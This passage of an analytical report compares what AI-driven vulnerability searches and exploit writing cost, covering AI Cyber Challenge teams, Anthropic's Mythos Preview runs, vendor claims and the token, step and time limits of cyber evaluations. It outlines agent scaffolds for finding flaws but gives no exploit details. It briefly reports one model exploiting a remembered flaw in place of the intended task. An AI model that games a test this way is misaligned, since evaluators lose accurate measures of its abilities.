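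The smaller, 50,000-line application shows why cost per finding is a poor guide to value. The simple scan returned 36 findings for $3, or about 8 cents each. The specialised agents returned eight for $50, and Claude Security, Anthropic's dedicated scanner, returned 19 for $236. Both more expensive scanners caught the two flaws that Contrast considered its clearest real discoveries, but the simple scan missed them.

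Contrast had little success using models for triage. When Claude judged 523 of its own findings, it confirmed 1.1% as real and referred 73% for further analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9% and referred 57%. Security engineers then reviewed the panel's results and found that half of the remaining findings were false.

Competition systems avoided much of this cost because they had to submit evidence. An input that crashes the program is far quicker to check than a written claim that a line of code looks dangerous. Theori's system started with up to tens of thousands of possible flaws in a project, but over the whole final only 55 of its proofs and 63 of its repairs counted as separate submissions. At Contrast's rate of $36 each, having a person check all 118, including the 21 proofs and 43 repairs that were wrong, would cost about $4,200 and raise Theori's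 cost per vulnerability from $935 to about $1,060. Theori had already paid for most of the filtering through model calls and computer time.

However, half an hour is probably too little for a repair. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write repairs for the planted flaws. Manual review showed that 20 of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without correcting its cause, and others changed what the program did. In the competition, the organisers paid for such reviews, so the teams' bills don't include them.

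### Bug bounties and wages

In its announcement, DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A software owner pays a bounty to an outsider for reporting a flaw, normally only if the report is valid and new. The searcher bears the cost of failed searches. A successful task in the competition could be a yes-or-no verdict on an alert the organisers had supplied, which no bounty programme would pay for.

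The closest equivalent in the competition is a previously unknown flaw. The teams found 25 of these, and dividing the total cost by 25 gives about $14,400 each. This overstates the cost of finding one, because the same money also paid for finding 54 planted flaws. If maintainers would have rejected some of the 25, however, the cost per accepted report would be higher than $14,400. The figure is well within DARPA's range for bounties, so the comparison does not show which is cheaper.

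Claims about human labour have a similar problem. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) put the $152 "significantly below human labor costs", and Axios called it a sharp discount on what security teams pay now, but neither gave a cost for people doing the same tasks. At Contrast's $72 an hour, $152 pays for about two hours of an engineer's time, and Theori's $935 per vulnerability pays for 13. An engineer who needed more than 13 hours on average to find and prove one of these flaws, including time spent on searches that found nothing, would have cost more than Theori's system did to run.

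## What do security companies and AI developers report spending per target?

Anthropic spent less than $20,000 searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, whereas most other companies' accounts of their bug-finding systems contain one cost figure or none.

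### A thousand runs on one operating system

Anthropic ran the search with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. The flaw lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections.

The search took 1,000 runs, at an average of less than $20 each. It also produced several dozen other findings, all less serious than the crash. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, model use cost an average of at most $330 to $560 per finding. Theori spent a similar amount on model use in the AI Cyber Challenge, about $340 per vulnerability, but most of those flaws were planted, whereas people had been auditing OpenBSD for decades.

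Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". The cost per success for the 27-year-old flaw has to include the other 999 runs, although those runs also produced the other findings. Each agent concentrated on a different file rather than retrying the same problem, so a second search would find the flaw cheaply if it reached the right file early.

Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. The runs found several important vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had fixed three of them by the time Anthropic published its account. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the library that every fuzzer had missed, though Anthropic did not consider it critical.

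The Linux kernel was harder. In several thousand scans, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did write nearly a dozen attacks that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Anthropic gives no cost for these scans, but at $20 each, 3,000 of them would cost $60,000.

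Writing an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, is a separate expense. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Failed attempts add much less to the cost of writing exploits than to the cost of finding new flaws. If a failed attempt costs no more than a successful one, a success rate above one half means that failures can at most double the cost per success. In the OpenBSD search, counting the other runs raised the cost of the most serious flaw about 400-fold.

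### Many short searches, then a check

Anthropic's scaffold was simple. The model first scored every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would score 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might score 5. Anthropic then started one agent per file, beginning with the highest scores, and essentially prompted each one to find a security vulnerability. The agent read code, ran the program to test suspected bugs, and produced either a bug report with a proof or a statement that it had found nothing. A final agent read each report and checked whether the bug was real and important.

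Giving each agent its own file makes hundreds of agents less likely to report the same flaw, and it limits rereading. *How Xint's Predictable Pricing Solves the Token Burn Problem* (Leano, 2026) claims that doubling the amount of code in a scan can multiply token use by four to ten. Rereading alone would multiply token use by about four in a single run that becomes twice as long. Leano calls the growth exponential, but a constant multiple for each doubling is a power law. In the fourfold case, token use grows with the square of the code size. If every file gets a fresh agent, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of files. Leano's employer, Theori, sells scans at fixed prices, so it has a reason to stress how unpredictable token bills are.

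Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, follows a similar sequence but is more elaborate, with more than 100 specialised agents. According to GeekWire, some scan the code for possible flaws and a separate group then debates whether each one is real. A later stage tries to prove that an attacker could use the flaw. Microsoft (2026) says the system uses the strongest models for difficult reasoning and cheaper ones for high-volume work, so that customers can trade cost against speed and the share of flaws found. One of those models is Microsoft's own, which *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* describes as the company's first for security. MDASH resembles the competition systems because Team Atlanta's ideas helped shape it. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft after the final, and Microsoft interviewed him about that influence.

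Xint, the commercial product line Theori developed after the competition, begins by picking out the parts of the code most likely to contain exploitable flaws, according to its product description. Theori's competition system filtered possible flaws in much the same way.

The cost of the final check depends on the type of flaw. A tool called AddressSanitizer can automatically confirm errors in how a program uses memory. An earlier Anthropic model reported 112 such bugs in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No similar tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because the program never does anything obviously forbidden. On top of the cost of the runs, Anthropic also pays security contractors to check reports before it sends them to maintainers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

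### Published figures compared

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine the source code of WordPress, the website software. The model found a way for an attacker without a password to take over a site. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the cost at $25. Two other companies independently reproduced the attack, which confirms the flaw but doesn't verify the cost.

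CyberInsider reports that Kues calculated the $25 as a share of a $200 subscription, for a little over ten hours of model time. The same work could cost much more at OpenAI's ordinary per-token prices. According to Techzine, the instructions were to use at most four agents and spend at least six hours on the task. Evaluators usually set only a maximum, but Kues also set a minimum to keep the agents from giving up early.

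Hacktron, another security company, gave a fuller account of its failures. It had Claude Opus 4.6 write an exploit for Google's Chrome browser from already public flaws. Over 22 sessions, the model failed with 27 approaches before one worked, and this stage used most of the tokens. *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (Paganini, 2026) reports the total bill, $2,283 for 2.33 billion tokens. The bill excludes the time of the person who ended hopeless sessions and steered the model towards better targets, work that Hacktron describes as exhausting.

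Hacktron paid slightly less than $1 per million tokens, probably because most of them were cached rereads, which are billed at a discount. A well-known estimate in Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* looks too high by comparison. It prices one attempt by Mythos Preview in an AISI test, with a budget of 100 million tokens, at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. Mythos Preview may well cost more per token than Opus 4.6, but most of its tokens would also have been discounted rereads.

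Breunig argues that if models keep finding exploits for as long as someone pays, defenders will have to spend more tokens on finding them than attackers do. The Linux result is evidence against that premise, since thousands of scans did not produce a remote attack. Defences can prevent models from finding some attacks, at least at the budgets tried so far.

The security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview on its own code for more than 500 hours. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that continuous scanning would use about $41,700 of tokens a month for each full-time employee, or $500,000 a year. This forecast doesn't include a cost per target or per flaw. The findings also needed heavy checking, so Tenable counts senior engineers' hours as well as dollars.

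Some of the largest results are reported without a cost. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. Anthropic reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software in the first month with Mythos Preview. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. *Announcing Xint Code* (Leano, 2025) describes critical flaws that Theori's new system found without human help in three widely used databases. Theori has since advertised that the system can scan millions of lines of code in a few hours.

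The table also includes three results from Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, which describes repeated searches for one flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Empty cells mean the account gives no figure.

| Reported by | Model | Target | Spending | Time | Runs or agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenBSD | under $20,000 | | 1,000 runs | several dozen findings, one serious crash |
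| Carlini and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | FFmpeg | about $10,000 | | several hundred runs | several important vulnerabilities |
| Carlini and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | Linux kernel | | | several thousand scans | local exploits, no remote one |
| Carlini and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | Linux kernel, known flaw | under $1,000 | half a day | | one exploit |
| Carlini and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | FreeBSD kernel | | several hours | hundreds of files | one flaw with a remote exploit |
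| Hacktron | mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Chrome, known flaws | $2,283 (2.33 billion tokens) | | 22 sessions | one exploit |
| Searchlight Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | WordPress | $25 of a subscription | just over 10 hours | up to 4 agents | one remote takeover |
| Tenable | Claude Mythos Preview | its own code | $41,700 per employee per month (estimate) | over 500 hours of testing | | |
| Microsoft | several | Windows | | | over 100 specialised agents | 16 vulnerabilities |
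| Anthropic, for Cloudflare | Claude Mythos Preview | Cloudflare's main systems | | one month | | 2,000 bugs |
| Xint | | V8, chosen flaw | $350 | 25 hours | | not found |
| Xint | | V8, chosen flaw | $43 | | | found |
| Xint | | V8, chosen flaw | $4.24 | 13 minutes | | found |

The rows describe different kinds of work, so the lowest cost does not show which system is best. Anthropic paid for a broad search that might have found nothing. Hacktron started from flaws that other people had discovered, and Xint already knew that its target contained a flaw.

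### One flaw in the V8 engine

Xint tested what an ordinary attacker with a credit card can do, rather than a laboratory with tens of thousands of dollars to spend. It had seven generally available models look for the same critical V8 flaw, which it says was not in their training data. The best of the early models ran for 25 hours, cost $350 and did not find it. A later model found it for $43, and an even later one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

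Xint gives two conflicting timelines for these results. The summary that accompanies the page places the $350 failure eight months before the $4.24 success. The main text places the failure in May, the $43 success in July and the $4.24 success in September, a span of about four months. Annualized, the drop from $350 to $4.24 would be about 750-fold if it took eight months and more than 500,000-fold if it took four. Neither rate could plausibly describe bug-finding in general.

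A rate calculated from the $350 would be misleading anyway, because that spending did not produce a success. The same model might have found the flaw in its first hour on another attempt, or never. The two successful runs are easier to compare, but luck could account for much of the gap between them. If every attempt with the September model cost $4.24 and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost $42.40 on average, almost exactly what the July run cost. Xint's announcement does not give the number of attempts per model. Judging by Bai and colleagues' repeated runs, a tenfold gap between single runs would be unusual but possible.

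It is also unclear how much of V8 the models had to search. If Xint pointed them at the part that contained the flaw, the $4.24 resembles the cost of the $50 run on OpenBSD, because it leaves out what an attacker would spend on other parts of the code before reaching the right one. An attacker also can't be sure there is anything to find.

Developers often want to compare generations of models on the same task, but once a flaw is public, a newer model may remember it. If Xint is right about the training data, this test avoids that problem, and the September model found the flaw by examining the code. In that case, the result proves that someone could buy this particular discovery for a few dollars in 2026. It doesn't establish the average cost of finding a critical flaw in V8, let alone in other software.

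### Cheaper tokens or better models?

The cost of finding a flaw can fall even if no provider cuts its prices. It is the product of three quantities:

*cost per success* = *price per token* × *tokens per attempt* × *attempts per success*

A price cut lowers the price per token. A better model may find the flaw more directly and use fewer tokens, or succeed more often and need fewer attempts. It may do both and still cost more per token than its predecessor.

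Xint's figures suggest that the better model mattered more in its test. The failed run cost $14 an hour, and the 13-minute run with the newer model cost about $20 an hour. The total cost fell because the newer model finished so quickly. Hourly cost is only a rough guide to token prices, since some models generate text faster than others.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cheapest model had changed by then, so the estimate combines the effects of lower prices, shorter answers and greater ability.

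*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers to separate discounts on existing models from improvements in quality. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52% a year. Most of the quality-adjusted decline therefore came from better models at a given price rather than from discounts. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length use so many more tokens.

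The estimates of a yearly halving and a 13-fold fall probably differ in part because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market. The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimate. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the yearly rate changed by two-thirds of the original estimate. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

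Token prices may have become more important since Zhu collected these data. In October, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that several public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, though none covers the whole market.

Epoch's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not hacking. The cost of a given score falls at different rates across these subjects, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. It also falls faster for newer abilities, at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

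If costs fell 13-fold a year, a $43 V8 discovery would cost about $28 two months later. If they fell 75-fold a year, it would cost about $21. Xint's $4.24 is far below both. Hacking costs may fall faster than the cost of solving science questions, the September run may have been lucky, or Xint may have chosen a flaw that suited the newer model, but one flaw is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

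For a broad search, the possible savings are large but very uncertain. If the cost of the $20,000 OpenBSD search fell at Epoch's average rate, the same result would cost about $1,500 a year later. It would cost about $4,300 at the slower rate and $270 at the faster one. But a company that has already found those flaws will want to look for harder ones, with newer models and longer runs, so its bill can stay the same or rise.

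### Searches that nobody publishes

A company has good reason to announce a serious flaw in famous software and little reason to announce that it searched and found nothing. In its 2026 blog headlines, for example, Xint announced flaws in nginx, WordPress, Android and Apple's operating systems, but no unsuccessful searches. It found one Android flaw in three hours, but it may first have spent three hours on each of many other drivers without success.

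The same effect can arise even if no company hides its failures. Suppose 100 researchers each spend $25 on a different program and one finds a serious flaw. That researcher can truthfully publish a cost of $25, but the group spent $2,500. Kues tried GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra soon after its release, when many other researchers were probably doing the same, and those who found nothing had little to write about. But even if 1,000 researchers had spent $25 each to produce the WordPress attack, the total of $25,000 would be only a twentieth of the $500,000 that Searchlight Cyber says brokers pay for one.

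Choosing a target with hindsight can have a similar result. In April 2026, Xint argued that publicly available models with good scaffolds could have found the flaws that Anthropic had used to present Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already published those flaws, so Xint's researchers knew which software was worth searching and what counted as success, which Anthropic had learned through a thousand runs.

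Companies publish failures when these support their message. Xint's $350 failure makes the later success look more dramatic, and Tenable, which sells security software, presents the high cost of running Mythos Preview as a reason to keep conventional tools. Selective reporting can therefore raise published costs as well as lower them. Carlini and colleagues' totals are more useful because they include the unsuccessful runs, but Anthropic still chose which projects to write about, and it described only a few searches in detail after finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

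A better measure would start with a set of known flaws and count how many a system finds per dollar. Xint's *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, the announcement of a September 2026 talk, proposes measuring recall, the share of the flaws present that a system finds, per dollar and per hour, along with the work of checking reports. It also proposes tracking the extra cost of each further bug, which an average can hide. If $100 finds nine flaws and another $900 finds the tenth, the average is $100 per flaw, but an eleventh would cost more than that. To calculate recall, a vendor has to count the flaws its system missed.

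## What limits do cyber evaluations set on each run?

AISI's limits for its hacking tests range from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Other evaluators limit steps or hours instead, and many published results have no stated limit. An evaluator who wants to compare models has to decide in advance when every run will stop, while a company looking for flaws can extend a search whenever that seems worthwhile.

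### Limits in current use

AISI uses its lowest limit, 2.5 million tokens, to estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. McFadyen and colleagues' study of larger budgets uses AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Limits are highest on cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at limits from 10 million to 100 million tokens on two ranges, "The Last Ones" and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

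Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran experiments alongside AISI but limited each run to 1,000 steps. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

Two public benchmarks from May 2026 set other kinds of limit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) allowed two hours per task. Its 898 tasks come from known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has one attempt to develop it into a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 flaws in V8 and allowed 300 steps, with no limit on tokens, time or money. It gave each model three attempts per flaw and awarded credit for 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

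Developers don't always keep a benchmark's original limits. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with a token limit instead of a time limit, and made five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw instead of three, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card also reports results for one and for four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code.

Empty cells in the table mean that the evaluator's account gives no figure.

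| Evaluation | Run by | Limit per run | Attempts per task | Handling of long histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon tasks | AISI | 2.5 million tokens | | |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | McFadyen and colleagues (AISI data) | 50 million tokens | 5 | compaction |
| Cyber ranges | AISI | 10 to 100 million tokens | 5 to 10 | compaction |
| Private hacking tasks | Irregular | 1,000 steps | | similar to compaction |
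| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | 2 hours (6 in an extra test of two models) | 1 | left to each developer's coding tool |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | a token limit of unstated size | | |
| ExploitBench, main test | Lee and Brumley | 300 steps | 3 | none |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | | 5 | |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | | 1 or 4 | |

Limits used to be lower, although few evaluators recorded them. AISI writes that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field's typical settings. If AISI is comparing those settings with its own budget of 50 million tokens, typical limits were 1 to 5 million. In 2024, AISI tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 47 capture-the-flag tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues list no published limit for either test. Limits are better documented for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested models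 on it with 100,000 tokens in early 2025 and 1 million by that November, and McFadyen and colleagues used 10 million.

OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in real software, because its models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. It has replaced them with ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench and SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines.

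### How different kinds of limit work

A step limit doesn't account for how much an agent does in each step. In the image hunt, an agent that writes a script to test 500 images uses one step, while an agent that tests them one at a time uses 500.

Lee and Brumley prefer to count steps, because a step is one round of thinking and one tool call for every model, whereas price and speed depend on the provider. Among models that reached a given stage of an exploit, the number of steps differed by no more than about a factor of two, but the time taken differed more than tenfold. The average run cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7 and $204 with Claude Mythos Preview, about 265 times as much.

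Under a time limit, a run can fail because the provider is slow or the agent has to wait for a program to compile. Lee and Brumley criticise ExploitGym's two-hour limit on these grounds and point out that the average number of steps per task differed about eightfold between models. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that speed explains only part of that gap. The fourth column below shows the average number of model calls divided by the average time.

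| Model | Average minutes per task | Average model calls | Calls per minute | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 375 | 5.4 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 104 | 444 | 4.3 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 286 | 4.3 | $21.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 54 | 3.8 | $3.40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 102 | 289 | 2.8 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 175 | 2.3 | $9.02 |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 246 | 2.1 | $6.39 |

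The eightfold gap is between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which often ended its runs early because it judged the flaw impossible to exploit. The fastest model made only 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest. That difference in speed still puts GLM-5.1 at a disadvantage. Its runs averaged 118 minutes, so nearly all of them used up the two hours, whereas GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks.

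A token limit doesn't depend on speed, but how much work it allows depends on which tokens count. AISI counts everything the model reads and writes, including what it rereads. OpenAI plots its ExploitGym results against output tokens alone and doesn't specify which tokens its limit covers. The difference is large in a long run. If each step of the image hunt adds 1,000 tokens to the history the model rereads, a limit of 1 million total tokens ends the run after 44 steps. If only output counts and the model writes at most 1,000 tokens per step, the same limit allows at least 1,000 steps.

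A spending limit favours models with low prices and setups with good caching. When Lee and Brumley connected directly to the providers, about 99% of requests could reuse stored results, compared with none through an intermediary service. The direct connection halved the cost without changing the scores, so a spending limit would have stopped the runs through the intermediary after about half as much work. Cost also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per run in Lee and Brumley's plain scaffold but $10 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It also built the first components of an exploit for 20 flaws in Codex, compared with 13 in the plain scaffold. Because prices fall, a fixed sum buys more work each year, so it is a poor basis for comparing models tested at different times.

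Evaluations can also set smaller limits within a run. In the non-hacking part of McFadyen and colleagues' study, a model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and the scaffold stopped any command after three minutes. In a hacking test, the same command limit would prevent a long fuzzing session unless the agent could run the fuzzer in the background.

Raising a limit has no effect on a run that the model ends by itself. In ExploitBench, runs by every model except Mythos Preview stalled with widely varying numbers of steps left, so the 300-step limit probably did not hold them back. Lee and Brumley also tested reminders, including a request to continue if a model stopped early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 built the first components of an exploit for 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8, and about three times as many of its runs ended early because of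 technical failures.

### Converting steps and hours into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues wanted to compare their token limits with the step or time limits of earlier evaluations. AISI already set its hacking limits in tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues only had to convert the limits for two software-engineering benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro stop after 50 to 250 steps, depending on the evaluator. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task.

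The conversion relies on the researchers' own recorded runs:

1. For each run, they found the point at which the published limit would have stopped it.
2. They added up all the tokens the model had used by then, including rereading.
3. They averaged these totals for each model over all its tasks and runs.
4. They took the median of the models' averages.

| Published limit | Estimated equivalent |
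|---|---|
| 50 steps | 473,000 tokens |
| 250 steps | 16 million tokens |
| 10 minutes | 932,000 tokens |
| 3.3 hours | 7.3 million tokens |

Five times as many steps required 34 times as many tokens, mainly because the agent rereads its growing history at each step. If every step added the same amount of text, token use would rise 25-fold, so later steps probably added somewhat more text than earlier ones. With time limits, token use grew more slowly than the limit, and 20 times as many minutes corresponded to only eight times as many tokens. Many runs had probably finished well before 3.3 hours, and an agent uses no tokens while it waits for a program.

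These equivalents apply only to the models and tasks they came from, but the same formula gives a rough conversion for hacking evaluations. The two SWE-Bench Pro estimates imply that each step added about 370 to 510 tokens. The table below assumes no compaction and either 500 tokens per step or, as in the image hunt, 1,000.

| Limit | If each step adds 500 tokens | If each step adds 1,000 tokens |
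|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 99 steps | 70 steps |
| 10 million tokens | 199 steps | 140 steps |
| 300 steps | 23 million tokens | 45 million tokens |

On this estimate, ExploitBench's 300 steps are much closer to AISI's limit for capture-the-flag tasks than to its limit for time horizons. Successful runs in ExploitGym averaged between 102 and 257 model calls, depending on the model. If their histories grew at these rates, many would have failed under a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

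Compaction stops the history from growing indefinitely, so the total number of tokens processed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. McFadyen and colleagues compact the history at 130,000 tokens, so each step processes at most about that many, and 50 million tokens allow at least about 385 steps. At that threshold, a run of 1,000 steps, Irregular's limit, would use at most about 130 million tokens.

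The same time limit allows some models many more steps than others. At the speeds Wang and colleagues recorded, two hours is enough for about 250 calls to GLM-5.1 or 650 to GPT-5.5.

### Why evaluators set limits

Large evaluations are expensive even with limits. At the average cost in Wang and colleagues' results, running GPT-5.5 once on each of the 898 ExploitGym tasks costs about $31,000. Because of the cost, they tested only two models with a six-hour limit. ExploitBench has far fewer tasks, but running Mythos Preview three times on each costs about $25,000.

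An evaluator with fewer tasks can afford a higher limit on each. Cybench, CVE-Bench and BountyBench, three older benchmarks that include writing exploits, have 40 tasks each. At $10 per run, the average at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, five attempts at each task would cost $2,000 per model for 40 tasks and about $45,000 for ExploitGym's 898. *CyberGym* (2025), which has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws, reports spending more than $40,000 on model credits, or only about $27 per task for all the models in the study combined.

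A shared limit also makes results comparable. If one model had 2 million tokens and another had 50 million, a difference in their scores could come from the models or the budgets. The same problem arises when an evaluator raises the limit between model generations, unless it retests the older models at the new limit.

For several years, low limits seemed to do little harm. AISI explains that many older models soon lost track of their situation, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Models from about November 2025 began to make better use of large budgets.

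AISI has another reason to keep the limit of 2.5 million tokens for time horizons. To estimate a horizon, it needs tasks that a model sometimes fails, and AISI reports that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate one. AISI therefore uses the limit to make the tasks harder, and the resulting horizon partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens. Even with the limit, the tasks have become too easy for the strongest models. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

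### Several attempts at each task

Extra attempts make up for a low limit only if the evaluator counts the best result. McFadyen and colleagues averaged five attempts per task for their main results, which makes a score more reliable but doesn't raise its expected value. Lee and Brumley counted a stage as reached if any of a model's three attempts reached it. An ExploitBench score can therefore draw on up to 900 steps per flaw, even though each attempt is limited to 300.

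OpenAI raised that budget further by making five attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching a stage in one attempt, it has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in five. A developer could therefore report a higher score than Lee and Brumley's without having a better model. Extra attempts can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, since GPT-5.5 had run code of its choice on only one of the 41 flaws, and only when using Codex. OpenAI suspects that the score may also be inflated because the model remembers old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, but recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

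More attempts don't help if each one is too short. When Mythos Preview fully exploited a flaw in ExploitBench, it typically finished between steps 110 and 200. With a limit of 100 steps, it would have failed most of those tasks however many times it tried, unless it found a quicker route. On a cyber range, each new attempt also has to repeat the early stages of the attack before it can reach the later ones. AISI allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each on the range "The Last Ones", and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of them.

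ExploitGym allows only one attempt, so bad luck is more likely to cause a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts, more time or specialised tools could raise the success rates.

### Which limits are public?

McFadyen and colleagues surveyed about 60 papers, system cards, announcements and leaderboards to see which limits they documented. Most concerned mathematics, medicine or software engineering, and the only hacking tests were AISI's. Of the 60 or so sources, 42 documented no token limit, 47 no time limit, 57 no step limit and 57 no spending limit.

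Those counts overstate the problem, because an evaluator who sets a token limit may have no step limit to report. A better measure is the number of entries that report no limit on tokens, steps, time or money, which is 36 of the 60 in McFadyen and colleagues' table. They include the model card for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reports no limits for its TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro results.

AISI gives token limits for its recent capture-the-flag tests and ranges, but the survey found none for its 2024 tests. The survey also lists $60 as a spending limit for AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, but AISI gives "below $60" as the highest cost of any run. The difference matters for repeating the test, because a spending limit would have stopped runs at that amount.

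OpenAI discloses some of its limits for GPT-6 Astra. The card's text mentions a token limit for ExploitGym without giving its size, and gives the number of attempts on ExploitBench but no limit on their length. OpenAI also had the model search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, using up to 64 agents. The model broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours and the official release after 12 more, and needed less than 12 hours for the operating system. The card gives no token count or cost for these searches. For Irregular's tests, the card reports that each success cost about a third as much as with the previous model, but doesn't give the dollar amount or the limits.

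Unreported limits make results especially hard to compare when several developers use the same benchmark. Anthropic includes both ExploitBench and ExploitGym in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Comparing those scores with OpenAI's requires knowing each company's limits and number of attempts. The tasks may differ too. OpenAI ran a later version of ExploitGym, with 869 tasks instead of 898 and no internet access, so the model isn't the only thing that changed in its comparison with Wang and colleagues' results.

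## How far apart are the two kinds of budget on a common scale?

The winner of the AI Cyber Challenge spent about eleven times as much on model use per target as a large-budget evaluation did. The average finalist spent about four times as much as the evaluation, and one team whose system stayed active to the end spent less than half as much. The comparison changes, and in some cases reverses, when budgets are measured in tokens, model calls or hours of processor time.

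### Dollars, calls and tokens per project

The calculation divides each team's bill by 53 projects and compares the result with the cost of five attempts at one AISI hacking task. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each team spread its spending evenly over all 53 projects, including the five unscored ones.
- One competition project corresponds to one evaluation task.
- The evaluator makes five attempts, as in the data McFadyen and colleagues used, and each costs AISI's average of about $10.
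- The $10 covers model use alone. AISI does not specify whether it includes the computers that ran the tasks.

The dollar figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues' totals, and the rest come from Kim and colleagues'. Empty cells mean there is no published figure.

| Per project or task | Models | Models and cloud | Model calls | Tokens read and written | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
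| Team Atlanta | $555 | $1,950 | 13,100 | 89 million | 12.1 million |
| Trail of Bits | $400 | $750 | 11,600 | 250 million | 7.6 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | $230 | $1,420 | 2,300 | 9.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Theori | $217 | $600 | 3,500 | 42 million | 2.1 million |
| Shellphish | $55 | $1,090 | 5,700 | 92 million | 3.9 million |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $21 | $750 | 700 | 3.2 million | 1.4 million |
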